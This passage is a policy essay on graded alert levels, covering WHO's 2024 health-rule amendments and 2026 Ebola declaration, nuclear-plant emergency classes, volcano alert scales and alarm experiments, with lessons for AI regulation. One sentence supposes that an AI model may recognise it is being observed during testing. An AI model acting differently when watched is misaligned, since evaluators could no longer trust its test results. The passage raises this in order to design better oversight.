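*Will new global health rules help make the world safer?* (Ravelo, 2024) reported that by April 2024 the draft amendments included an "early action alert" for events that fell short of an international emergency, and a "pandemic emergency" as a level above it. Lawrence Gostin, a professor of global health law at Georgetown University and a member of the committee that reviewed the amendments, wanted more steps. WHO would first alert the world to a potential emergency, then declare an intermediate one, then a full one, and finally an emergency "with pandemic potential". He argued that declaring a pandemic emergency is "almost too late", and that gradual steps would protect WHO from being accused of raising a false alarm, as it was in 2009.

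The 2009 example doesn't support the last part of Gostin's argument. WHO had six phases and went through them in order, but critics still accused it of raising a false alarm, because the top phase meant that the virus had spread widely and the public took it to mean that the virus was very dangerous. Having more levels protects an agency from that accusation only if each level is based on what its audience cares about.

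The World Health Assembly adopted the amendments on 1 June 2024. They included the pandemic emergency but not the early action alert. The negotiators worked mostly in closed drafting sessions, so the reasons for the omission have to be inferred from public objections. Ravelo noted that a review committee had already warned that an intermediate level would not fix countries' failure to act on WHO's advice. The drug industry's international federation complained that terms such as "early action alerts" were too vague for companies to assess, according to Health Policy Watch's *Praise and criticism as talks to amend international health rules near conclusion*.

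A second negotiation probably made agreement harder. The same governments were writing a separate pandemic agreement and intended to use the regulations' definitions in it, as Health Policy Watch's *WHO Group is ‘Very Close’ But Fails to Agree on Changes* reported. Any level defined in the regulations might later determine when a country had to share vaccines or a manufacturer had to give up part of its output. It is much harder to agree to an early alert when nobody yet knows which obligations another treaty will attach to it than when the alert only provides information.

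Countries with new outbreaks had a further reason to be wary of an earlier official alert, because it could bring earlier travel bans. When South Africa quickly reported the Omicron variant of the coronavirus in November 2021, other governments responded with such bans. Phelan and Gostin (2025), in *The International Health Regulations (Fourth Edition)*, point out that these bans give governments an incentive to delay their reports.

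### The higher step that was adopted

The amended regulations treat a pandemic emergency as a kind of international emergency. The director-general first decides whether an event is an international emergency and, if it is, must then consider whether it is also a pandemic emergency. The event must involve a communicable disease and meet all four of these conditions, or be at high risk of meeting them:

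- It has spread widely to and within several countries.
- It exceeds the capacity of their health systems.
- It causes substantial social or economic disruption.
- It requires rapid, equitable and better coordinated international action involving the whole of government and society.

This definition corrects the main fault of the 2009 phases because wide spread is still necessary but no longer enough. A mild influenza that hospitals could cope with would not qualify, however many countries it reached. The phrase "at high risk" also allows the director-general to act on a forecast, which partly addresses Gostin's worry that the declaration would come too late.

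But the new level has almost no measures of its own. Phelan and Gostin found that the amendments mostly add the words "pandemic emergency" wherever the regulations already mentioned an international emergency, and give the higher level no separate powers or consequences. For example, WHO's new duty to help countries get vaccines and medicines begins with an ordinary international emergency. The pandemic agreement, which the Assembly adopted in May 2025, is meant to add measures specific to the higher level. In a pandemic emergency, manufacturers that take part in its scheme would have to aim to offer WHO 20% of the vaccines, treatments and tests they were producing. If the scheme takes effect, a change of level will again trigger vaccine supply, as it did in 2009, but WHO would know about the contracts in advance.

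The amendments entered into force on 19 September 2025. The United States had rejected them on 18 July, when Secretary of State Marco Rubio and Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. said the amendments threatened American sovereignty. The text gives little support to this objection, since WHO's recommendations remain advice. A country that rejects amendments stays under the older version of the regulations, in which the ordinary international emergency is the highest level. The United States, which had proposed an intermediate alert, therefore has no new level, and two versions of the scale are in use.

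### Ebola in 2026

The first known use of the new distinction came on 17 May 2026, when Tedros declared an international emergency over an Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda but said it was not a pandemic emergency. The outbreak was caused by Bundibugyo virus, which has no approved vaccine or treatment. The Congolese authorities had confirmed only eight cases in Ituri province but suspected 246 more and 80 deaths, and Uganda had found two infected travellers with no apparent link to each other (WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026)).

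Tedros was the first director-general to declare an emergency before convening the committee. He told reporters that he had done so because of the urgency, according to a WHO (2026) transcript, and the committee agreed with him two days later. In January 2020 he had waited eight days for a divided committee to agree. A small, early outbreak may be easier to call an emergency now that the word no longer implies the worst. Tedros did not give this reason, however, and the difference could also be explained by Ebola being a more familiar danger than the coronavirus was.

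Tedros called the pandemic emergency the "new and highest classification". Within days, Health Policy Watch's *Ebola outbreak is a deadly regional threat* described the ordinary international emergency as WHO's second-highest level of alert. The ordinary emergency had dropped one place on the scale, although its criteria and measures had hardly changed. WHO assessed the Ebola risk as high in the region and low for the world, and the change let it demand a strong response in central Africa without suggesting that people in Europe or Asia faced another COVID-19.

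The declaration came with three sets of advice. WHO asked the two affected countries to isolate patients, stop exposed people from travelling abroad for 21 days and screen everyone leaving through airports, seaports and main land crossings. It asked neighbouring countries to prepare laboratories and response teams and to approve the use of experimental treatments in advance. It asked all other countries not to close their borders or restrict travel and trade. In August it again issued different recommendations to groups of countries according to their risk (WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026)). WHO was therefore grading its measures within a single declaration by place instead of by level, which is close to what the critics of the American colours had wanted.

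By 17 November the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) had nonetheless confirmed 11,613 cases and 5,678 deaths, and infections had also appeared in Kenya and Nigeria (WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026)). Tedros kept the international emergency in place the next day. In August he had again decided that the event was not a pandemic emergency, although the committee considered its growth in the DRC of "grave concern", according to WHO's report of the meeting.

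The Ebola epidemic has killed nearly half of its confirmed patients, but it remained on the lower of the two levels because it had not spread widely enough for the higher one. That is correct under the definition, but a donor government that reads the levels as a ranking of severity could conclude that Ebola matters less than a milder disease in more countries. This would be the reverse of the confusion in 2009, when people took a high pandemic phase to mean a severe disease.

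No one knows whether the lower alert level weakened the response. WHO named insecurity as the greatest obstacle, and fighting had displaced more than 100,000 people in Ituri, in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, in the two months before the declaration. Uganda had the same virus under the same declaration but detected no new cases between 16 July and the August meeting, so local conditions explain more of the difference between the two countries than the alert level does.

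### Too early and too late

The mpox emergencies show how hard it is for a single declaration to satisfy everyone. In July 2022, nine members of the Emergency Committee opposed declaring an emergency and six supported it, but Tedros declared one anyway. *The 2024 Amendments to the International Health Regulations* (2024), an article on the international law blog Opinio Juris, criticises him for doing so after only five deaths, in an outbreak mostly confined to one group of people. It argues that the regulations should reserve declarations for very severe hazards, and that the COVID-19 emergency also lasted too long, given the disease's low average fatality rate. The COVID-19 example is weak, because a low fatality rate across a very large number of infections still killed millions.

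Clark's Independent Panel has the opposite complaint. *Declaring A Health Emergency Is A ‘Signal Of Failure’* (Cullinan, 2026) quotes Clark telling a briefing, "Once a public health emergency is declared, it means we're already acting too late." The panel's October 2026 report on mpox found that the virus had circulated in Africa for over fifty years before the first declaration. Wealthy countries used vaccines after 2022, but the Democratic Republic of the Congo, the centre of the epidemic, had none. Signs of a new variant appeared there in 2023, but the second declaration came only in August 2024.

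Both complaints make sense if different measures have different thresholds. Five deaths may be too few to justify measures that disrupt travel and trade, while a single cluster of a changing virus justifies sending tests and vaccine to a few clinics. An early action alert could have covered the second case. But Clark and Els Torreele, who wrote the panel's report, put more weight on steady investment in local health care and research, so that someone detects an outbreak before WHO has to classify it. The Ebola virus had already been spreading undetected for some time when Tedros declared an emergency in 2026, and more alert levels would not have revealed it sooner.

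### Steps below and above an existing declaration

A lower alert level is useful if it allows some action that would otherwise wait for the full declaration. In January 2020 that might have been money for laboratories or a duty to share patient data within a day. Without such a measure, the lower level mainly gives a divided committee something to agree on, and it could delay the full declaration. The members who split on 22 January would probably have settled for an intermediate alert, and they might then have felt less pressure to meet again a week later.

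Adding a higher alert level changes how governments interpret the one below it, even if the lower level's definition stays the same. In 2020, governments treated the word "pandemic" as the signal to act, although WHO had used it only in a speech and it was not a formal alert level. Now that it is an official level, they can more easily justify waiting for it. WHO could reduce this risk by stating at each declaration which measures are due immediately and which, if any, depend on the higher level.

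The same would apply to AI if Congress created an alert level below a national emergency. The alert would have to let an agency take at least one measure it could not take before, such as sending inspectors to a developer, or companies would wait for the emergency itself. The agency would also have to decide whether to grade danger or spread. A scale that counted models would rank a modest hacking ability found in twenty freely downloadable models above an ability to design a new pathogen found in one unreleased model. Once the levels were public, insurers, state legislatures and government buyers could write them into their own contracts and laws, as European health ministries did with phase 6, so the agency would need to find out what depended on a level before raising it.

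## Levels set by physical warning signs: nuclear plants and volcanoes

Nuclear plants and volcano observatories raise their alert levels on instrument readings, often before anyone is hurt. A government with evidence of an AI system's capabilities is closer to their position than to that of WHO, which counts infections that have already happened, or of Britain, where most rises in the threat level have come within a day of an attack or the discovery of a plot. Plant operators have an easier job than volcanologists because engineers designed the reactor and can calculate which readings come before a meltdown, whereas a volcanologist has to judge whether a swarm of small earthquakes will lead to an eruption.

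### The four emergency classes

All American nuclear power plants use the same four emergency classes. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses the plants, defines each class in *Emergency Classification* by the state of the plant and the response that follows.

| Class | State of the plant | What the declaration sets in motion |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual event | Safety may have declined | Operators get ready and begin a systematic assessment |
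| Alert | Safety has declined substantially, or could | Emergency staff stand by, and outside authorities receive current information |
| Site area emergency | Functions that protect the public have failed or probably will | Response centres open, monitoring teams go out, and evacuation staff report to their posts |
| General emergency | The core is damaged or soon will be, and a large release is possible | Officials start predetermined measures to protect the public, such as evacuation |

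Security events count too. If attackers took physical control of a plant, it would be in a general emergency even with the core intact.

The scheme came out of the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Emergency Preparedness*, plants already had emergency action levels by November 1975. These are the observable conditions that put a plant into an emergency class. They were of little help on 28 March 1979, when a relief valve stuck open at four in the morning and let cooling water escape. A light in the control room suggested that the valve had closed, but it showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close. The operators thought the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted. They declared a site emergency just before seven o'clock and a general emergency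 at 7:24.

Two days later, NRC officials recommended an evacuation after learning of a radiation reading of 1,200 millirem an hour. They thought it had been taken outside the plant, but a helicopter crew had taken it directly above the plant's vent. The governor eventually advised pregnant women and preschool children within five miles to leave. About 140,000 people left, though the advice did not apply to most of them.

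The next year NRC published guidance for a standard scheme, which every plant had to adopt in some form.

### Counting barriers

Three barriers keep radioactive material away from the public: the metal cladding around the fuel, the sealed system that holds the cooling water, and the containment building. Each plant has a list of readings, such as core temperature or radiation inside containment, that indicate the loss or potential loss of each barrier. The general guidance now comes from the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the industry's trade association. The NRC endorses this guidance, and each plant fills in its own numbers.

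An operator can then determine the emergency class largely by counting the barriers that are lost or threatened. The plant is on alert if either the cladding or the cooling system is lost or threatened. It is in a site area emergency if any two barriers are lost or threatened, and in a general emergency if two are lost and the third is lost or threatened. Separate triggers cover radiation that has already escaped. A projected dose of 10 millirem beyond the site boundary means an alert, 100 means a site area emergency, and 1,000 means a general emergency.

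The guidance also covers doubtful readings. One trigger for an unusual event is a release that stays above twice the permitted limit for an hour. NEI (2012), summarizing that year's revision, tells the emergency director to declare as soon as the release seems likely to last that long. If nobody knows when it began, the director must assume the hour has passed. The same revision dropped readings from perimeter radiation monitors, partly because plants might not maintain these monitors as carefully as their other equipment and because the surroundings can affect them.

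Emergency directors can also declare an emergency on their own judgement. On 23 August 2011, a magnitude 5.8 earthquake in Virginia shut down both reactors at the North Anna plant and cut off its outside power. The plant declared an alert twelve minutes later. According to Operations Support Services' *2011 U.S. Nuclear Power Industry Emergency Classification Notifications* (2012), later analysis indicated that the shaking had exceeded what the plant was designed to withstand, which would have required an alert anyway. If the plant had needed to wait for that analysis, it would have declared the alert much too late.

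### A loss of power, step by step

A reactor needs electricity to pump cooling water even after it shuts down. At 11:02 p.m. on 3 August 2020, Unit 1 of the Brunswick plant in North Carolina lost grid power. The reactor shut down automatically, and emergency diesel generators started. At 11:12 the operators declared an unusual event, which they ended the next afternoon when grid power returned, according to Operations Support Services' *2020 U.S. Nuclear Power Industry Emergency Classification Notifications* (2021).

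The fault went no further, but the 2012 guidance set out what would have followed if it had:

1. If a generator fails and only one source of power remains for fifteen minutes, the plant declares an alert. Another failure would leave the safety systems without mains power.
2. If the last source fails for fifteen minutes, the plant declares a site area emergency. Batteries still run the instruments and some valves, and the people who would carry out an evacuation go to their posts.
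3. If operators cannot expect to restore power within a set number of hours, often four, or if readings show that the core is no longer losing enough heat, the plant declares a general emergency.

The operators can therefore declare the highest emergency class before the core has melted, and evacuation staff should already be in place when they do.

At each alert level, the plant has fifteen minutes from the first indications to classify and declare the event, then fifteen more to notify the state and counties. It must tell the NRC as soon as possible and within an hour. In a general emergency, the plant should send a recommendation with the notification, such as evacuating certain areas. The governor or another outside official decides what to do, mainly for a zone of about ten miles around the plant.

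NRC's *Public Protective Actions During a General Emergency* (2025) explains that the fifteen-minute limit on notification is based on a 1975 study in which radioactive material could begin escaping thirty minutes after an accident started. If a plant took all the time allowed for declaring an emergency and notifying the state, the state would hear just as such a release began and would still have to decide what to do. More recent studies indicate that operators would have more than thirty minutes before a release. NRC is now considering whether the timing should depend on the type of reactor.

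The rules for lowering the level are just as specific. The North Anna plant moved from an alert to an unusual event the morning after the earthquake, based on inspections and the state of its equipment. It ended the unusual event two hours later, when staff had finished their inspections and conditions no longer met the criteria.

### The argument over needless declarations

Operations Support Services, a consultancy that has tracked declarations since 2008, compiles its counts from the NRC's event reports. The counts include a few research reactors and fuel plants.

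| Class | Declared in 2011 | Declared in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual event | 50 | 9 |
| Alert | 12 | 0 |
| Site area emergency | 0 | 0 |
| General emergency | 0 | 0 |

The Virginia earthquake and its aftershocks account for sixteen of the unusual events in 2011 and one of the alerts. Eight of the other alerts involved toxic or flammable gas, such as a chemical leak that could keep workers out of part of a plant. The higher classes are very rare. From 2002 to 2011 there were two site area emergencies, and only one was at a reactor, the LaSalle plant in Illinois.

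Even excluding the earthquake, the drop from 2011 to 2020 is far larger than the closure of about ten reactors can explain. The consultancy attributes the drop to the 2012 revision, for which NEI had compared the risk behind each trigger with the definition of its class. The revision removed triggers that were too sensitive. For instance, loss of the containment barrier alone no longer required declaring an unusual event.

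The 2020 reports illustrate the case for removing such triggers. The Monticello plant in Minnesota declared an unusual event because a helicopter hovered over it for about ten minutes. The helicopter was inspecting power lines for another utility. Watts Bar in Tennessee declared one for a fire that turned out to be smoke from an overheated transformer. Both plants later retracted their declarations. The Millstone plant in Connecticut, which still used the 1980 guidance, declared one because people felt an earthquake too weak to set off its monitoring instruments. By the consultancy's count, only three of the year's nine declarations would remain after excluding retractions, the two events at other facilities, and any that power plants would not have made under the new guidance.

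Under the cost-loss rule, though, a step that takes as little effort as declaring an unusual event should produce many false alarms. Monticello's operators could not know at first who was in the helicopter, and the declaration took some telephone calls and an afternoon's attention. Fewer declarations also mean less practice. By the end of 2020, no American plant had declared an alert for two years, so many control-room crews had declared one only in drills.

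NEI also has a conflict of interest, since it is the trade association and drafts the rules that determine how often its members must report trouble. NRC's approval is a check on this, and NEI published its reasons for each trigger, so outsiders can judge them. NRC has since accepted another revision of the guidance, from 2024.

In 2020 Thomas McKenna petitioned NRC to ensure that protective measures in a general emergency, the highest alert level, do more good than harm, because moving frail people in a hurry can kill more of them than radiation would. After the 2011 Fukushima disaster, Japanese authorities attributed more than 2,000 deaths in the prefecture to the hardships of evacuation and displacement, whereas nobody died of acute radiation sickness. NEI supported the petition, and the campaign group Beyond Nuclear opposed it. One objection NRC received was that evacuation planning needed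 expanding and that the change would reduce the industry's liability. NRC denied that the change would affect liability and agreed in July 2025 to consider the petition's issues in its rulemaking. The proposed rule that NRC (2026) announced a year later would allow emergency planning zones tailored to each plant's design.

If evacuation is more dangerous than officials assumed, it needs a higher threshold, and the less drastic measures at the lower classes become more valuable. McKenna's objection therefore does not count against having classes.

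### Volcano levels and aviation colours

The US Geological Survey (USGS), which monitors the country's volcanoes, adopted a national alert scale in 2006, with four levels for people on the ground and four colours for pilots and airlines.

| Ground level | Aviation colour | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Green | Typical background activity |
| Advisory | Yellow | Unrest above the known background |
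| Watch | Orange | Escalating unrest with uncertain timing, or an eruption of limited danger |
| Warning | Red | A dangerous eruption is imminent or under way |

A volcano's ground alert level and its aviation colour code usually match, but they can differ. A lava flow heading for houses justifies a warning on the ground, but the colour can stay at orange if the flow gives off little ash. The colours originated in Alaska after a KLM airliner flew into ash from the Redoubt volcano in December 1989 and lost power in all four engines. The crew restarted them and landed safely. This kind of warning suits airlines because they have dispatchers on duty around the clock and can respond fairly cheaply by flying around the ash.

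Volcano alert levels don't prescribe measures on the ground, so county officials and emergency managers decide what to close and whom to move. The definitions contain no numbers either, so the scientists at each observatory must decide what counts as "escalating". A national threshold would be hard to choose, because fifty small earthquakes in a day might be routine at one volcano and alarming at another. Rising magma can also stop underground, so even strong unrest often ends without an eruption.

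Carina Fearnley, a specialist in warnings at University College London, studied how scientists at five USGS observatories made these decisions. In *Assigning a Volcano Alert Level* (2013), she found that they considered wider social and environmental risks as well as volcanic activity, including how raising the level would affect other people. *Standardisation of the USGS Volcano Alert Level System* (2012), which she wrote with three colleagues, concluded that the single national scale came about more because of social, political and economic pressures than scientific need. Observatories had previously used systems suited to their own volcanoes and the people near them, and some found the common scale hard to fit to local conditions.

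Scientists have good reason to consider the consequences of setting an alert level, since they know roughly how people will react to it. But the harm from acting may then be counted twice. Suppose an observatory issues an advisory instead of a watch because a watch would hurt local hotels. The county takes the advisory as a purely scientific estimate and makes its own allowance for the hotels. Both have acted reasonably, but the public gets less protection than either would have chosen with full information. The British separation of threat level from response level is meant to prevent this double counting.

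### Long Valley and the cost of a notice

American volcanologists worry about consequences partly because of what happened at Long Valley, a large volcanic basin in eastern California. In May 1980, a week after Mount St. Helens erupted in Washington, four earthquakes of about magnitude 6 shook the area around Mammoth Lakes, a ski resort on the edge of the basin. Surveys found that the ground had risen by about 25 centimetres. Earthquakes continued, and in May 1982 the USGS issued a notice of potential volcanic hazard, the lowest of the three levels it then used.

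Residents learned of it from the *Los Angeles Times* the day before the official announcement and a few days before the Memorial Day holiday. Visitors stayed away and house prices fell. Local people began calling the agency the "U.S. Guessing Society". The county built a second road out of town in case of an eruption. Business owners objected to the name "escape route", so the road became the Mammoth Scenic Loop. Voters removed county supervisors who had supported it.

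No eruption followed, so the notice was a false alarm in the sense used here, though there was good evidence for a low-level warning. The scientists had meant only that an eruption was possible, but the town's residents had never had to interpret such a notice before, and they had recently seen television coverage of an eruption that killed 57 people.

In 1983 the USGS replaced its three levels with a single formal hazard warning, which was in effect a binary declaration. It then had no official way to describe unrest that fell short of the warning. Scientists at Long Valley later went back to grades, using letters in a 1991 plan and four colours in its 1997 successor. Both plans described in advance the kind of activity that would trigger each grade and how the USGS would respond. When a large swarm of earthquakes struck in late 1997, it didn't meet the written criteria for yellow, so the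 colour stayed green. Scientists could point to a document that local officials already had. The plan was probably not the only reason the town was calm, since residents had lived with earthquakes for fifteen years.

### Merapi and a scale with no steps left

Indonesia's volcano agency uses four alert levels, and its handling of Merapi in 2010 is among the best examples of a graded warning that worked. Merapi stands in a densely populated part of Java and had erupted every few years, usually on a small scale. That autumn, earthquakes, summit swelling and gas emissions all went well beyond what scientists had recorded before its recent eruptions.

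| Date in 2010 | Level | Evacuation radius |
|---|---|---|
| 20 September | II | None |
| 21 October | III | None |
| 25 October | IV | 10 km |
| 3 November | IV | 15 km |
| Night of 4–5 November | IV | 20 km |

The first explosion came on 26 October, about a day after the order to evacuate. It killed some thirty people who had stayed or gone back, among them Mbah Maridjan, the mountain's traditional spiritual guardian, who had refused to leave. The largest eruption began just after midnight on 5 November and sent flows of hot gas and rock about 16 kilometres down one valley. Officials were extending the evacuation zone to 20 kilometres at around the same time, but this came too late for some villages near the edge of the old zone.

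The 2010 eruption of Merapi killed more than 350 people, and nearly 400,000 evacuated. Surono and colleagues (2012) estimated in *The 2010 Explosive Eruption of Java's Merapi Volcano* that the warnings saved 10,000 to 20,000 lives. Surono ran the volcano agency at the time, so the estimate is partly an assessment of his own work, but volcanic flows ran through villages that thousands of people had left.

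The intermediate levels gave officials a month at level II and four days at level III to prepare. The scale reached its top level on 25 October while the danger was still growing, so officials could not use it to signal any further increase. The agency could keep its response proportionate only because it could also adjust the radius.

### Ontake: deaths at the lowest level

The Japan Meteorological Agency's volcanic alert scale has five levels, each with an instruction. At level 2 people must keep away from the crater, and at level 5 residents must evacuate. Mount Ontake in central Japan was at level 1, officially labelled "normal", when it erupted at 11:52 on 27 September 2014. It was a clear Saturday in the autumn-leaf season, and hikers were eating lunch around the summit. Fifty-eight people died, and searchers never found five others.

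There was a warning sign on 10 and 11 September, when instruments recorded 52 and then 85 volcanic earthquakes. The agency's criteria for level 2 at Ontake listed fifty a day as one consideration among several. Its scientists saw no ground swelling or continuous tremor, and the daily count then fell, so they left the level unchanged. They did send local authorities bulletins about the earthquakes. Tremor began eleven minutes before the eruption, and the ground started to tilt about seven minutes before. The agency raised the level to 3 at 12:36, when rock had been falling on the hikers for most of an hour.

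This was clearly a missed event, though a hard one to forecast. Ontake's eruption was a steam explosion, in which heated groundwater bursts out with little or no new magma. Such eruptions often give only slight signs beforehand. Level 2 would have closed the area around the crater, where most of the victims were. A court in Nagano prefecture ruled in 2022 that the agency had kept the alert at level 1 without sufficiently considering the evidence. The court still refused the families damages because it could not be sure that a proper review would have raised the level in time. The Tokyo High Court also rejected their claim in 2024.

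The agency has since changed the label for level 1 from "normal" to a reminder that the volcano is active. The old label was misleading, but changing it doesn't settle what should happen when only one written criterion is met. At a nuclear plant, crossing a single action level is normally enough to raise the alert level.

### Whakaari: a higher level and the same tours

In New Zealand, scientists did raise the alert level for Whakaari, also known as White Island, a privately owned volcano off the North Island that tourists reached by boat and helicopter. On 18 November 2019 GeoNet, the national monitoring service, moved it from level 1 to level 2, meaning "moderate to heightened" unrest. In early December GeoNet reported that eruptions might be more likely than normal, but that current activity posed no direct hazard to visitors. Tours continued, and on 9 December the volcano erupted with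 47 people on the island, 22 of whom died.

New Zealand's scale runs from 0 to 5, and levels 3, 4 and 5 describe eruptions already under way. Level 2 was therefore the highest possible warning before an eruption, though a tourist who heard "two out of five" might reasonably have thought the danger modest. No rule required anyone to stop or reduce the tours at that level, and the tour companies, which had their own safety plans, continued to run them.

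An invented example shows why leaving the decision to operators and customers was risky. Suppose the chance of an eruption in the next four weeks is 10%, tours keep about forty people on the island for four hours a day, and an eruption would kill half of those present. A visitor who stays for ninety minutes has about a 1 in 9,000 chance of dying, which some people would accept for an unusual day out. But the expected number of deaths across all visitors over the four weeks is about 0.33. A regulator would compare that figure with a month of lost ticket sales, and would probably close the island or at least allow fewer people ashore at once.

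New Zealand's workplace safety regulator later prosecuted thirteen parties, and five years after the eruption lawyers were still arguing over who had been responsible for acting on the alert level. A court convicted the company that the owners used to manage the island, but the High Court overturned the conviction in 2025, finding that the company had granted access to the land but had not controlled the tours.

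### Which kind of evidence AI tests produce

Winson and colleagues (2014), in *An Analysis of the Issuance of Volcanic Alert Levels During Volcanic Crises*, reviewed eruptions between 1990 and 2013. They judged that only 19% of the alert levels in force before the eruptions accurately reflected the danger. For larger eruptions, which tend to give longer and clearer signs, about 30% did. The scientists who set these levels were experienced and had hundreds of past eruptions to learn from.

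Evidence of an AI model's capabilities resembles volcanic unrest much more than a reading in a reactor control room. Reactor engineers can calculate how long the fuel will last once the water stops circulating. AI developers choose a model's design and training, but they can't work out from these what it will be able to do, or which test score comes before serious harm. A model that helps a tester plan a cyberattack has shown an ability, as a swarm of earthquakes shows that something is moving underground, but a real attack or an eruption may never follow. AI evaluators also lack the volcanologists' record of past cases, and a model, unlike a volcano, may recognise that it is being observed.

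The body that sets an AI alert level will have to use judgement, under the same pressures that Fearnley described. Companies' capability thresholds look like nuclear plants' action levels, but they are closer to the threshold of fifty earthquakes a day at Ontake, which is sensible but which nobody can connect to a known chance of disaster. The Japanese agency treated that number as one factor to consider. A safer rule for AI would raise the alert level automatically when a model crosses a written threshold, and let a named official lower it again only by publishing a reason. This would produce more false alarms, so the first measures would have to impose little burden.

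The safeguards around a model are a better match for the nuclear method. Suppose a developer relies on filters that block dangerous requests, monitoring that detects misuse, and security that prevents theft of the weights. People can observe the loss of each one fairly directly. A regulator could require an alert when one safeguard fails on a model already judged dangerous and a higher level when two fail, with a report due within a fixed number of hours in both cases. The number of failed safeguards would mean less than it does at a reactor, because an intruder with an administrator's password might disable the monitoring and copy the weights in the same night. Reactors have had this problem too. At Fukushima, one tsunami flooded the backup power for several reactors.

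An agency that had reached its top level for one model could also still widen the measures, much like widening the radius at Merapi, first to other models from the same developer and then to competitors' models with similar abilities.

The level just below the top needs the most careful design, since it will usually be the highest one in force before any harm occurs. If it only describes the risk as "heightened", each developer will decide for itself whether to keep selling access, as the tour companies did at Whakaari. The level should automatically trigger a measure, which could be modest, such as a halt to new customers until a second team has repeated the tests.

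## Experiments on graded warnings and false alarms

Terrorism alerts, pandemic phases and volcano levels differ in too many ways for their histories to show whether grading itself helps, or how much damage false alarms do. Psychologists have run laboratory experiments on both questions, mostly with alarms like those in cockpits and control rooms. Other researchers have compared how Americans respond to tornado warnings in places with more and fewer false alarms.

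### One cut-off or several

Signal detection theory treats an alarm as a score that triggers a warning when it passes a cut-off. Faulty cases tend to score higher than sound ones, but the two groups overlap, so any cut-off produces some false alarms (sound cases above it) and some misses (faulty cases below it). Lowering the cut-off reduces misses but adds false alarms. The gap between the two groups' average scores, in standard deviations, is called *d′*. It measures how well the score separates the groups, and it doesn't depend on where the cut-off is.

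A binary alarm gives the same signal for a score just above the cut-off as for one far above it. A likelihood alarm uses two or more cut-offs, so the operator can see roughly how probable a fault is. Rebecca Wiczorek and Dietrich Manzey, psychologists in Berlin, used a three-stage likelihood alarm in an experiment published in 2014. The table shows roughly how it sorted each hundred containers of a chemical product, of which about thirty were faulty. The figures for amber and green are calculated from the alarm's settings.

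| Signal | Faulty | Sound | Chance of a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red alarm | 14 | 2 | 88% |
| Amber warning | 15 | 37 | 29% |
| Green | 1 | 31 | 3% |

A binary alarm with the same lower cut-off would show red for all 68 suspect containers, each with a 43% chance of being faulty. Participants lost two points for either a needless repair or a missed fault, so by the cost-loss rule a repair was worthwhile only if the chance of a fault was above 50%. They would therefore do best to ignore the binary alarm, making 30 errors per hundred containers, compared with 40 if they obeyed every alert. With a graded alarm on an equally sensitive instrument, they could repair only at red and make 18 errors.

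### Likelihood alarms in the laboratory

Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz proposed likelihood alarms in 1988. Their participants did a tracking task while judging, with help from an automated monitor, whether four numbers on a display came from a "signal" or from noise. The monitor improved performance on both tasks, and the graded version helped people divide their attention without necessarily adding to their workload. But the graded version outperformed a binary alarm only when the workload was high, and the study had only four participants.

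In Wiczorek and Manzey's experiment, sixty participants ran a simulated chemical plant. They ordered supplies by doing subtraction sums while a new container came up for inspection every eight seconds. Half had the binary alarm and half had the graded one. Within each group, half could also open a picture that showed for certain whether the container was faulty.

| Response | Binary alarm | Graded: red | Graded: amber |
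|---|---|---|---|
| Repaired, when no check was possible | About two-thirds | 99% | 31% |
| Repaired without checking, when a check was possible | 1% | 63% | 1% |
| Checked first | 92% | 37% | 92% |

When people could not check, those with the graded alarm made fewer wrong decisions. When they could, the two groups did equally well on the containers, but those with the graded alarm completed more orders because they spent less time checking. They also reported more trust in their alarm, although it declined during the session when they could check. They mostly checked amber warnings, and most of those were false.

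With graded warnings, people still ignored unreliable alarms, but these were now the amber ones. When people couldn't check, they ignored about two-thirds of amber warnings, even though about half the faulty containers were given one. People could ignore an intermediate AI alert in the same way if they could only restrict a model or do nothing. Repeating a test would give them a way to check, as opening the picture did in the experiment.

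### When more levels stop helping

A later experiment by Anna Zirk, with Wiczorek and Manzey, is less favourable to grading. They used the same plant without the check, told participants how reliable each signal was, and compared four alarms.

| Alarm | Chance of a fault at each alert level |
|---|---|
| Binary, low cut-off | 43% |
| Binary, high cut-off | 69% |
| Three-stage | 29%, 88% |
| Four-stage | 18%, 50%, 88% |

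The binary alarm with the high cut-off did best. Its users missed the fewest faults, even though it stayed silent for more faults than any other alarm. They responded to nearly every alert, whereas most people with the low-cut-off binary alarm responded to only some of theirs. The four-stage alarm was significantly better than the low-cut-off binary one at helping people tell faulty containers from sound ones, but the three-stage alarm's smaller advantage could have been due to chance. People completed about the same number of supply orders with all four alarms.

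Ten of the fourteen people with the four-stage alarm ignored most of the lowest warnings, and half treated the middle ones as full alarms. They had more or less reduced four stages to two. This was sensible, because when the chance of a fault is 50% and the penalties are equal, repairing and ignoring have the same expected penalty. An extra level is useful only if it separates cases that call for different actions. WHO's reviewers made the same criticism of the six influenza phases.

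The right number of levels also depends on where the cut-offs are. Balaud and Manzey (2015) varied the number of levels in an experiment with 48 people. The Berlin laboratory has reported that four levels worked better than three when the cut-offs were slightly different.

The high-cut-off binary alarm did best partly because its cut-off suited the penalties. The experiment's settings imply that it missed about 8 of 30 faults and raised 10 false alarms, while the low-cut-off alarm missed about 1 and raised 38. If the penalty for a missed fault were ten times that for a needless repair, the total penalty for obeying every alert would equal about 90 needless repairs with the high cut-off and 48 with the low one. Participants also had only one protective measure, the repair, so one well-placed cut-off was enough. A government choosing among inspections, access limits and a shutdown has no single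 cut-off that suits all three.

### False alarms in the laboratory

The Israeli psychologist Shlomo Breznitz did the early work on false alarms and described it in his 1984 book *Cry Wolf*. He threatened volunteers with an electric shock, cancelled it, and then threatened them again. Their physical signs of fear were weaker the second time. This shows that a threat is less frightening when it is repeated after being cancelled, but people who are less afraid may still take shelter. PrepareCenter's *False Alarms and Near Misses* (2023), a briefing note for people who issue warnings, adds that those who respond to a false alarm can feel foolish and think they have wasted their effort.

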